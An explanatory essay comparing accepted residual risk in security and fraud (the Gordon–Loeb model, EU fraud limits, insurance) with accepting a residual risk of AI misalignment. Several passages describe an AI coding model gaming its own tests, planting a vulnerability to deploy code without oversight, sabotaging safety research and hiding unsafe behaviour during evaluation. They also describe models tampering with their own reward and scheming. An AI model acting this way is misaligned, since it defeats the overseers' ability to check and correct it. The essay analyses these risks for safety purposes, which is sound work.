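# Can a residual risk of AI misalignment be acceptable, as a residual risk of misuse is?

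## Residual risk, misuse and misalignment defined

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its chosen safeguards. For example, a bank that issues payment cards could stop almost all card fraud by phoning the customer before every purchase. It does not, because past some point extra protection costs more than the fraud it prevents. Instead, the bank refunds the victims, records the loss and keeps issuing cards.

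An AI developer can face a choice that looks similar. Suppose a company uses its own model for safety research, having it write the code for experiments and grade the behaviour of the company's next model. The company has trained the model to be honest and monitors its work. There is still some chance that the model deliberately sabotages the research, for instance by planting a bug that makes a dangerous successor look safe. Can the company treat that chance as the bank treats fraud, reducing it to some level and accepting what remains?

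The example is plausible. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, which would leave people little time to notice problems and react. Under their plan, AI may therefore take on more of the safety work.

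### Risk before and after safeguards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", in a vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints unchanged in *Risk Management* (2022). This definition includes unexpected benefits. People who work on safety use the word more narrowly, to mean the severity of a harm together with its likelihood, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains. In this sense, a developer does not yet know the risk of sabotage if they know how likely it is but have no idea how much damage it would do.

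Security teams often multiply likelihood by impact. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a risk's "exposure" as the total loss if the event happens times the probability that it happens. Its sample risk register, a table in which an organisation lists its risks, gives the theft of a PC from the reception area a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1. The exposure is 7.5%, which counts as low, so the organisation accepts the risk and spends nothing on it. A ransomware attack on the financial systems scores 0.9 on both scales, and the organisation spends $3.7 million on mitigation. The theft is nearly as likely as the attack, so the difference in exposure comes mostly from the damage each would do.

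However, multiplying probability by severity can give very different risks the same score. A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $10,000. A large bank can cover a $1 million loss from a year's profits, but a $10 billion loss might bankrupt it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper about autonomous robots, makes the corresponding point about AI: a low probability "does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable", whereas a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair. It also recommends that assessors consider how many people the system exposes to harm, how vulnerable they are, and whether several small risks could add up to a serious one.

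Inherent risk is the risk before anyone acts to reduce it. For the company in the example, it is the risk from a model with no safety training that works unmonitored and has free access to the company's code. Residual risk is what remains once the company has added the training, the monitoring and the limits on access. NIST's glossary lists three official definitions of *residual risk*, which differ mainly in what has been applied to reduce the risk: security measures, controls and countermeasures, or "risk responses" in general.

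Quinn and colleagues also distinguish actual residual risk, which remains after management has acted, from target residual risk, which is the amount an organisation prefers to carry, knowing that it will act to change the risk. The argument about misalignment is mostly about the target. But a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text states that residual risk can contain unidentified risk, which makes actual and target residual risk harder to compare. For example, a method of sabotage that no one at the company has thought of is part of its residual risk, even though no register lists it.

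To accept a residual risk, an organisation needs some rule for deciding whether the risk is tolerable. A stated rule of this kind is a risk acceptance criterion. ISO's broader term is "risk criteria", the terms of reference for judging how significant a risk is. In "risk evaluation", an organisation compares its analysis with those criteria. "Risk acceptance" is an informed decision to take a particular risk, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. Because the decision must be informed, a company that has never asked whether its model might sabotage the research has not accepted that risk, even though it is running it.

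Acceptance is only one of four responses to risk in NIST's guidance. An organisation can also transfer part of the loss to somebody else, usually an insurer. It can mitigate the risk with further controls, or avoid it by giving up the activity that creates it. When the residual risk is above the acceptable level, Quinn and colleagues want the risk owner, who has the authority to manage the risk and is accountable for it, to ask whether more controls would lower it. If the burden of the response would outweigh the benefit of the activity, the owner may look for a way to avoid the risk. For the AI developer, that would mean keeping the model away from the safety research or not building such a model at all.

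Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set numerical criteria, such as accidents per flight-hour or deaths per plant-year, but AI developers mostly do not. Ziosi and colleagues find that the leading companies rely on capability thresholds, levels of performance at which a model triggers particular safeguards. These thresholds track what a model could do but leave out much of what determines how likely the harm is, such as who is trying to cause it and in what setting. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make sure that the residual risk is acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues point out that it does not fully settle the principles for that judgment. NIST's framework for AI risk deliberately lets organisations, communities and regulators decide how much risk to tolerate.

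### Who the adversary is

Security vocabulary developed around human opponents. In NIST's definition, which the US health-emergency agency ASPR reprints, an adversary is an individual, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. In Quinn and colleagues' glossary, a threat source is either a malicious person or an unintended or unavoidable situation, such as a natural disaster, a technical failure or a human error. A model that deliberately undermines the people overseeing it fits neither description well, because it is not a person and its actions are not accidental.

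Shah and colleagues sort AI risks into four areas according to which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against bad people differ a good deal from defences against bad AI. In two of the areas, no actor has bad intent. Mistakes are harms that the AI system causes without realising it, and structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The other two areas are misuse and misalignment.

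Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The adversary is the user, and the standard example is a hacker who uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. Shah and colleagues add that the harm must go against the developer's intent, so their definition excludes a developer who uses its own model to cause harm.

Misalignment means that a model acts on aims or reasoning that its developers did not intend and would reject. The adversary, if there is one, is the model. In Shah and colleagues' short definition, a misaligned system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, which raises the awkward question of what a model knows. In their longer definition, which avoids this question, an output is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle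 predict, so it must be present in the model or in its training. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, to identify it. If a model jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told the model about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment because the cause of the harm lies outside the model.

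This definition covers a very wide range of behaviour. One example is a loan-scoring system that marks down applicants from a minority group. Another is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. The definition also covers cheating at coding. In a scenario Shah and colleagues imagine, developers reward a coding model according to how many of its changes go live, and the model learns to write weak tests that its own code easily passes. It also takes shortcuts where human reviewers are unlikely to look.

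The same scenario then gets much worse. The developers grow confident in the model, give it more permissions and watch it less. The model uses the new permissions to slip in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code later without any oversight, and from then on it is working against its overseers. Its goal is still to get changes deployed, but it now has more ways to pursue that goal. Some experimental evidence supports this kind of progression. Shah and colleagues describe work by Denison and others in which models that had the chance to game their training in small ways, such as by flattering the user, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. Because this happened only occasionally, it is a weak basis for a forecast, but it does show that the mild and serious forms can be connected.

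Accepting a residual risk of mild misalignment looks quite ordinary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), includes an example in which the risk owner may choose to accept the extra sycophancy that comes from training a model on human ratings. The question is harder for severe misalignment, such as a model that plants vulnerabilities, and an argument for tolerating sycophancy does not automatically apply there.

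That end is distinguished by an adaptive adversary, an opponent who observes the defences and chooses how and when to act in response. A storm is not adaptive, because its timing does not depend on whether the backup generator is working. Card thieves adapt by testing stolen cards on small purchases and moving to whichever shop has the weakest checks. Banks still tolerate some fraud, so adaptation alone cannot separate misalignment from misuse. A more promising difference is the adversary's position. The thief has to get in from outside, while the developer has given the model its access and its tasks. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow from computer security and plan for the model as an "untrusted insider". In that case, a breach, an event in which an adversary gets past a safeguard, may begin with permissions that the defender granted.

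The two kinds of adversary can also work together. A misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company, which Shah and colleagues count as both misuse and misalignment. A developer also cannot always reduce both risks together. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods for aligning a model plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they think methods without this side effect are possible in principle. If they are right, a developer who insists on the lowest possible risk of misalignment may increase the risk of misuse.

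### What a coherent target would have to be

Someone who calls a residual risk of misalignment an incoherent target could mean any of three things.

One complaint is that "the chance that this model sabotages our research" is not well defined, because there has to be some fact it describes. For card fraud, that fact is the share of purchases that are fraudulent. It is less obvious that there is such a fact for a model that could behave well on a million tasks and deliberately sabotage the one that matters.

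Another claim is that nobody can measure the residual risk. A quantity can be well defined but unknown, as when a bank loses a definite sum to fraud that no one there notices. Measurement may be even harder with AI, because the model being tested can interfere with the test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts nuclear regulators, who state residual risk with an explicit analysis of the uncertainty, with testers of advanced models, which may mask unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. The paper therefore treats an apparent pass as possible evidence of deception.

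The last complaint is that knowing the figure exactly does not justify aiming at it. A bank might know exactly how much its lax checks cost customers whom it never refunds, and still have no right to make that amount its target. Van Lier and colleagues use the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between a risk that people accept and one that is ethically acceptable. People may put up with a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative.

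These complaints are partly independent. Nobody can measure a quantity that does not exist, but a developer may have good reason to keep reducing a risk without being able to say how large it is.

There are three main positions on whether a developer may accept a residual risk of misalignment. The first, which van Lier and colleagues defend for autonomous robots, is that the risk becomes acceptable once developers have limited it, can justify it publicly and keep their assessment open to revision. The second is more conditional and holds that the risk is acceptable only while people can still catch the harm and undo it. The third and strictest is that no level of risk is acceptable from a model more capable than its overseers.

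## Why security practice accepts some breaches

The strongest argument for aiming at a breach rate above zero comes from the standard model of the trade-off that a bank makes with card fraud, which dates from 2002. A defender who wanted to minimise their total costs would stop reducing the risk well before it disappeared, even if they could push it as low as they liked.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

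*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm deciding how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. The potential loss, L, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. Without extra spending, the firm's expected loss is therefore vL.

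Spending an amount z lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, which is plausible if the firm buys the most effective protection first. They also assume that the firm can get the chance as close to zero as it likes, but never to zero. They note that a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground would be perfectly secure, but nobody could use the information on it.

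One family of functions that fits these assumptions is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. The net benefit of the spending is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The firm should keep spending for as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. Differentiating shows that another dollar reduces it by αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for z gives the optimal amount:

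z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If αβvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar does not pay for itself, and the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose an attack on a company's customer database is certain, has a 40% chance of success, and would cost $10 million if it succeeded. Let β be 1 and α be 0.00001 per dollar. The first $100,000 of security spending then halves the chance of a breach to 20%, while the next $100,000 lowers it only to about 13%. In the formula, αβvL is 40, and its square root is about 6.32. The company should therefore spend about $532,000, which leaves about a 6.3% chance of a breach.

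To reduce the chance of a breach to 1%, the company would have to spend $3.9 million, about $3.4 million more than the optimum. Its expected loss would fall by only about $530,000.

With more at stake, the company should accept a smaller chance of a breach:

| Potential loss | Optimal spending | Remaining chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $532,000 | 6.3% | $632,000 |
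| $10 billion | $19.9 million | 0.2% | $20 million |
| $10 trillion | $632 million | 0.006% | $632 million |

Each time the potential loss grows a thousandfold, the acceptable chance of a breach shrinks by a factor of about 32. That chance never reaches zero, and the expected loss the company accepts keeps growing.

If the loss has no upper limit, no finite budget is optimal, because no budget brings the chance of a breach exactly to zero. However much the defender has already spent, a large enough loss would justify spending more. Gordon and Loeb rule this case out by assuming that the loss is finite and below some very large number. They say the model is not meant for national assets or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic, because it describes a risk-neutral firm, which is indifferent between a gamble and a certain payment of the same expected value. A firm that might lose everything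 would pay extra to avoid the gamble.

The optimal risk can also be high. Gordon and Loeb examine a second family of functions, S(z, v) = v^(αz+1), in which very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With α at 0.00001 and a potential loss of $400,000, a firm should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. At a vulnerability of 0.8, it should accept an 80% chance that an attack succeeds. Their example is the news that a firm is trying to sell one of its business units. So many people know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost more than a leak would.

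Frequent breaches therefore do not by themselves show that firms spend too little on security. In a survey that Gordon and Loeb cite, 91% of respondents had detected a security breach in the previous twelve months. Some of those firms were probably careless, but a firm that had spent the right amount could also have had a breach.

### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

The model's best-known result is a ceiling on z*/(vL), the share of the expected loss that a firm should spend on protection. For the first family of functions, the ceiling is (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which is 25% when β is 1 and rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows. For the second family, the ceiling is also 1/e. The company with $10 million at stake spends about 13% of its expected loss, well below the ceiling.

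*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) shows that the 1/e ceiling also holds for many other functions. It holds whenever the breach probability is log-convex in spending, which means that each further dollar cuts the probability by no larger a percentage than the one before. To see why, let r be the ratio of optimal spending to the expected loss that remains. At the optimum, another dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which fixes the slope of the logarithm of the expected loss. That logarithm is convex, so it never falls below its tangent, and the original expected loss must be at least e^r times the remaining one. Optimal spending is therefore at most r·e^(−r) times the original expected loss, and r·e^(−r) is never larger than 1/e.

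Lelarge derives log-convexity from a simple model in which a firm chooses from a set of protections, and each one multiplies the chance of a breach by a fixed factor, whatever else the firm has installed. This requires the protections to fail independently. If a single flaw defeats three of them at once, the three together reduce the chance of a breach only as much as one would.

The ceiling does not apply to every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions, a question they had left open. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who had dropped some of the original assumptions, including steadily diminishing returns. Willemson kept all the assumptions and still found functions for which the firm should spend almost 50% of its expected loss. If the function's second derivative does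 not have to be continuous, the figure can get arbitrarily close to 100%. A later paper on the model, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), acknowledges that the 37% rule does not always hold.

Willemson's functions start from v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of perfect security. When k is close to 1, the chance of a breach falls almost linearly to zero as spending rises, so the last dollar buys nearly as much protection as the first. If perfect security then costs a little less than the expected loss, the firm should buy nearly all of it and end up with almost no risk. The case for tolerating breaches therefore depends on diminishing returns. If the last part of the protection is cheap, even a defender who cares only about money should buy it.

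The model also represents the attacker as a fixed probability of attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that when the attacker chooses a strategy too, it can be rational for the defender to spend as much as the whole potential loss.

### How organisations accept breaches in practice

Few organisations know their own α and β, and Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities. Organisations still accept residual risk, some of them very formally.

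Before a US federal agency runs an information system, a senior official has to authorise it. NIST's glossary defines this *authorization to operate* as a decision to "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), only this authorising official can accept the risk, and the official cannot delegate the decision. The agency does not need a plan to fix a known weakness that the official accepts, but it has to keep the weakness on record and watch for changes. The authorisation either expires on a set date or continues under regular review.

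The signature is meant to stop organisations from accepting risks without noticing. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Residual Risk and the Dangerous Comfort of Mitigation*, security consultant Jeffrey Slotnick describes how this usually happens. A firm worried about its own staff installs monitoring and access controls, then lists the insider threat as "mitigated" in its risk register. Executives stop asking about it, although many employees still have far more access than they need. Nobody in such a firm has made the informed decision that acceptance requires. Slotnick writes from experience and offers no data.

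European payment law even puts a number on tolerated fraud. Banks and other payment firms must normally apply strong customer authentication to online payments, for instance by asking for a password and then a code from the customer's phone. Under the article on *Transaction risk analysis*, they may skip this for payments that their monitoring identifies as low-risk, if their fraud rate is no higher than a reference rate. FF News, a financial technology site, gives the reference rates as 0.13% for payments of up to €100, 0.06% for up to €250 and 0.01% for up to €500, so a firm must have a lower fraud rate to skip authentication on larger payments.

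The article on the *Calculation of fraud rates* defines the rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling quarter. Fraud counts in full even if the firm gets the money back. The measure works because payment firms process huge numbers of payments and customers tend to report missing money.

Many security teams also "assume breach", meaning they plan as if an attacker were already inside the network. They divide the network into segments so that one stolen password opens only part of it, keep backups that an intruder cannot reach, and practise restoring the system from them. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues model this as a sequence in which the defender installs preventive controls, the attacker observes them and attacks, and the defender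 then recovers. The defender chooses the budgets for prevention and recovery together.

When a company can recover well from breaches, it is rational to tolerate more of them. Suppose the company in the worked example can keep better backups that halve the damage from a breach, from $10 million to $5 million. Its optimal spending on prevention then falls to about $347,000, and the acceptable chance of a breach rises from 6.3% to 8.9%. Its total expected cost, counting prevention and breaches, drops by about $370,000, so the backups are worth buying at any price below that.

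Insurance covers part of the remaining risk. Rios Insua and colleagues have the defender choose an insurance policy alongside the security controls, because better controls usually bring a lower premium. This is good business for the insurer as long as its customers' losses are mostly unrelated. Suppose 10,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects about 100 claims a year, and the total will rarely be far from $100 million. Now suppose instead that all the firms use the same software, and that there is a 1% chance per year of a flaw that hits every one of them. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would have to pay $10 billion all at once, perhaps once in a century.

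Insurers try to keep rare, very large losses out of their policies. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its underwriters to exclude certain losses from standalone cyber policies, including those from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. The NotPetya malware had shown in 2017 how large the losses from one attack could be. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and a White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. A firm can therefore insure against much of the cost of an ordinary breach, but it may have to bear the rarer and larger losses itself.

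### The conditions for tolerating breaches

Tolerating breaches makes sense for these defenders because the loss from each breach is bounded and they can recover from it. Breaches are also numerous and partly independent, the defenders learn from them, and whoever accepts the risk also bears the loss. An AI developer that wants to treat sabotage by its own model as a bank treats fraud would need to show that the same conditions hold for sabotage.

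The last of these conditions often fails in ordinary security, because the company doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose that a breach of the customer database does $10 million of damage, but $9 million of it falls on the customers. According to the formula, a company that counts only its own $1 million should spend $100,000 and accept a 20% chance of a breach, more than three times the chance it would accept if it bore the whole loss. The company's calculation is correct, but its customers face an expected loss of $1.8 million that they never agreed to.

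Such side effects may lead private firms to invest less in security than would be best for society, even when each firm acts rationally, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). In Lelarge's model of networks where an infection can spread from one computer to another, security investment is always too low, because part of the benefit of protecting a computer goes to everyone else on the network. Fraud limits are one remedy, since they stop a payment firm from choosing its fraud rate purely to suit itself.

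Whether an organisation learns from a breach depends partly on who pays for it. After an attack, NIST's framework has the organisation look for the root cause of any unauthorised change to its systems and then adjust its detection tools, firewalls or staff training. This takes money and attention, and Jardine, Leverett and Geer argue in *Hezah! Ransomware* that data breaches should give a firm little incentive to invest in security afterwards, since most of the cost falls on other people. The organisation also has to notice the breach. A bank sees thousands of frauds a year, so it can tell within weeks whether a new check works. If a firm has never detected an intrusion, its security may be good or its detection may be poor, and it cannot tell which.

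The Gordon–Loeb model covers a single period with one decision and one outcome, so it leaves out both this learning and the question of whether the defender survives a breach. Suppose the company with the $10 million database faces the same problem every year and always spends the optimal amount. With a 6.3% chance of a breach each year, it has about a 73% chance of at least one breach within 20 years. If it can absorb a $10 million loss, this is fine, and its average costs over a long enough period will be as low as possible. If one breach would bankrupt it, it has about a 73% chance of going out of business within those 20 years and losing the benefit of a low long-run average.

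Independence matters for a similar reason. When breaches are numerous and independent, the total loss each year stays close to its average, and the defender can budget for it. But real risks are often correlated. The Council of Economic Advisers points out that firms share vulnerabilities, so breaches occur across many firms in patterns that are hard to anticipate. Gordon and Loeb did not model a single investment that protects several sets of information with correlated risks. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends their model to attacks that arrive in bursts. A defender can still tolerate some breaches when risks are partly correlated, but needs larger reserves than the average loss alone would require.

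### Heavy-tailed losses

The assumption that losses are bounded is questionable even without AI. Cyber losses have a heavy tail, which means that a few events are many times larger than the typical one and account for much of the total.

In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette (2010) studied how many people's personal data each recorded breach exposed. They found that the probability of a breach exposing at least V people's data falls in proportion to 1/V^0.7, so breaches ten times as large are only about five times as rare. Larger breaches therefore contribute more to the total number of people exposed. If this pattern continued without limit, the average breach size would be infinite, and there would be no finite expected loss to put into the Gordon–Loeb formula.

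Later evidence is less extreme. In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest (2016) found that the sizes of US data breaches fit a log-normal distribution well, which also has a heavy tail but has a finite average. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the previous decade. Both studies counted exposed records, and a breach that exposes a thousand times as many records does not necessarily cost a thousand times as much, so the tail of the financial losses may be thinner.

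The loss from a breach must have some limit, because a firm holds data on only so many people. But if Maillart and Sornette are right about the shape of the tail, the average loss depends heavily on where that limit is. Raising the assumed maximum a hundredfold roughly quadruples the average, with no change in the recorded breaches. With β at 1, a firm that followed the Gordon–Loeb formula would then accept half the chance of a breach that it did before, because of a guess about an event that has never happened.

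## The case for an acceptable level of misalignment risk

In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm could always lower its risk further, but it stops when the next dollar of protection would save less than a dollar. People who defend an acceptable level of misalignment risk often start from a stronger claim, that no developer could reach zero risk however much it spent. If that is true, anyone who deploys an AI system has to accept some risk of misalignment, and the sensible aim is a level they can justify.

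### Why full alignment may be impossible

Van Lier and colleagues make this argument about robots capable of open-ended learning. Designers give such a robot the general task of learning as much as possible, and it finds new goals by following signals such as novelty or surprise. The designers cannot list in advance everything the robot will learn or every place where people will use it. They also have no probabilities for these possibilities, which van Lier and colleagues therefore call unknowns rather than uncertainties.

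One solution would be to give the robot good values, so that it behaves well even in situations nobody foresaw. Designers could try to build a moral agent, which chooses for itself to follow moral standards. Van Lier and colleagues doubt that this is feasible, partly because it might require something like consciousness. Even if it worked, the agent might arrive at different values from those of the people around it.

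Many researchers therefore try to teach a system a set of values or build them in. Van Lier and colleagues draw on work by Iason Gabriel and by Tan Zhi-Xuan and others to identify four challenges for this approach. All four would arise for a robot that helps in a care home. Whoever chooses its values will leave out the views of some residents, relatives or staff (authority selection). A short list of values leaves a lot open to interpretation, while a long one will contain conflicts, such as between letting a resident walk alone and preventing a fall (value selection). Residents who are happy for the robot to film them today may object in five years (genuine value change). Even if everyone agreed on the values, the designers might not be able to teach the robot all the background assumptions and exceptions that come with them (technical realisation).

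Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is "both theoretically and practically impossible" and that incidents of misalignment will keep happening. Their argument is more convincing for mild misalignment than for sabotage. Because people disagree about values and change their minds, no robot can satisfy everyone. But a robot that upsets some residents by following its designers' values perfectly is not misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense, since its designers would endorse its reasons. Hardly anyone would approve of a model hiding a dangerous flaw in its successor, so disagreement about values does not make such sabotage inevitable. Only the challenge of technical realisation applies directly to it, and that challenge shows only that instilling values is difficult, not that it is impossible.

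Another reason to accept some risk is that tests cannot prove the risk is zero. If a robot completes 10,000 jobs without hurting anyone, its true rate of harm could still be about 3 in 10,000, because a robot with that rate would have a 5% chance of completing them all without an incident. A million harmless jobs would lower this figure to about 3 in a million, but no finite number would lower it to zero. The calculation also assumes that future jobs are like past ones, which is doubtful for a robot that keeps learning. A developer who waits for tests to prove that the risk is zero will therefore never deploy anything, even if the risk really is zero.

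### The playground and the three requirements

Van Lier and colleagues compare the designer's problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builder does. To make accidents rare and minor, the builder can keep the equipment low, put soft ground under it, remove sharp edges and warn parents to stay close to the harder climbs. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, one would also want to know how often children fall, which equipment causes the worst injuries, who is most exposed, and whether the builder has skipped any reasonable precautions.

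This aim differs from making a system as aligned as possible, because a system can be very closely aligned overall and still learn one behaviour that people find intolerable. For example, a care robot might be patient and gentle all year but have learned to keep the doors locked during a fire alarm, because residents sometimes wander off. Its average behaviour would look excellent, so van Lier and colleagues want developers to assess the remaining risk of harm directly.

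They consider that risk acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to revision. A risk is limited if there are credible limits to the harm the system can do. Whether a risk is limited depends on its likelihood and severity, how long the effects last, whether people can reverse them and what resources the system has. For the AI company whose model does safety research, those resources would include the model's computing power and its access to the company's code.

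Justification is about fairness. A robot might put only a few people at risk, but those people might all be low-paid workers who had no say in the decision. Van Lier and colleagues therefore ask who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.

The assessment also has to stay open to revision because circumstances change. An inspector may have been right to approve a metal slide in a cooler decade, but summers have become hotter and children have burned themselves on playground equipment, so that approval is now out of date.

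### Deployment as a social experiment

Van Lier and colleagues point out that people already limit the harm from animals whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. A dog does not share its owner's values, but its body, past learning and surroundings restrict what it can do. Animals "act unpredictably in a predictable manner", so people can adapt their own behaviour and put up fences in the right places. Developers should make robots predictable in the same way.

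They should also introduce robots gradually, as a social experiment. Van Lier and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. The experimenters proceed in small, documented steps and change course or stop if they can no longer limit or justify the risk. The resulting framework has four stages.

The first is system alignment, in which developers test whether the robot works reliably and make its appearance match its abilities. For instance, eyes that cannot see are misleading. Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot looks human but can move in ways that no human can, so people near it may misjudge what it will do next.

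Then, during context alignment, nurses, regulators, ethicists and others who know the setting list what could go wrong there. They decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable only after further reduction. If the robot does not meet their standards, it goes back to its developers.

During normative alignment, an organisation such as a hospital or museum tests the robot under several overseers. The organisation slowly widens the area in which the robot works and phases out unwanted behaviour. This produces an "authorized envelope" of behaviours the robot may learn. The robot enters private homes only after this, in the stage of individual alignment, and must stay within the envelope. Van Lier and colleagues suggest licences for owners of specialised robots, similar to those for exotic pets, along with insurance and a team that can remove a malfunctioning robot.

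The staged approach works if problems show up early, while they are still small. A robot that grips people's arms too hard will probably do so in the hospital before it does so in anyone's home. But the coding model in Shah and colleagues' scenario gained its developers' trust before misusing its permissions. A model like that could pass every stage and gain more access each time.

### Where the argument stops

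Van Lier and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem. They say in a footnote that setting final goals is a feature of full autonomy, which is "not at issue here". In another, they set aside the possibility that a system might choose its own objectives or override the ones it was given. They want to deal with misalignment that comes from technical faults, known uncertainties, human behaviour and triggers in the environment, because people can control these more easily than a system that misbehaves. They treat the robot as a hazard, like a dog or a high climbing frame, rather than as an adversary that plans around the safeguards.

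They also leave systems based on large language models to future work. A robot is predictable largely because its body limits what it can do. A language model that can run code and send messages has no comparable physical limits. A developer can limit its access instead, but the model may be good at finding ways around those limits.

Van Lier and colleagues refuse to excuse a catastrophic harm on the grounds that it is unlikely, and this limits the argument even for robots. Suppose the AI company found that its model had only a one-in-a-million chance of sabotaging the safety research, but that the sabotage could lead to the release of a dangerous successor that nobody could recall. Under their requirements, the company would still have to limit the damage the sabotage could do. Their argument therefore supports accepting a risk only if the possible harm is limited, however unlikely the harm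 is.

### What EU law requires

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act legally requires the residual risk of high-risk systems to be acceptable. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, applies this requirement to the residual risk from each hazard and to the overall residual risk. The article does not define "acceptable", and its phrase "is judged to be acceptable" does not specify who judges. The provider will presumably make the first judgment, since it has to run the risk management system.

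Before a provider accepts any residual risk, the article requires it to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information they need. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. The law does not specify values for these thresholds.

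Paragraph 3 restricts the article to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. Read literally, this leaves out any hazard that nobody yet knows how to reduce. That would be strange, since such a hazard is one of the strongest reasons not to deploy a system.

Before the Act passed, the legal paper *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach to judging "acceptable" risk unworkable. It supported amendments that would bring reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits into the judgment, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. The draft applied the test to "any" residual risk, whereas the final text refers to the "relevant" residual risk. This gives providers more discretion but still does not specify when they can stop reducing risk.

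Technical standards were supposed to help, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets them. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* also says further guidance is needed.

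Ziosi and colleagues explain that the EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to build a safety margin into their risk thresholds. The margin should allow for a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, tests that don't reveal everything it can do, and safeguards that somebody circumvents or switches off. Such a margin comes closer to addressing the problem of an adversarial model, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

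### Residual risk in a safety case

Safety engineers have a more detailed procedure for deciding what to accept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which applies their methods to advanced AI, describes residual risk as "necessarily existing risk". For example, a nuclear plant always has some chance of a radioactive spill because it cannot run without radioactive material. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they make it less likely or less harmful and document what they did, so that the risk owner can decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

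*Clear, Compelling Arguments* applies this to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers would reject. OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The rate of scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. According to the paper, the remaining scheming may count as residual risk that the developer accepts.

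The example shows that a developer can follow the procedure for misalignment as well as for misuse. The paper uses nearly the same steps for the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so they use human feedback to train the model to withhold it. Because the feedback is imperfect, they then add deliberative alignment.

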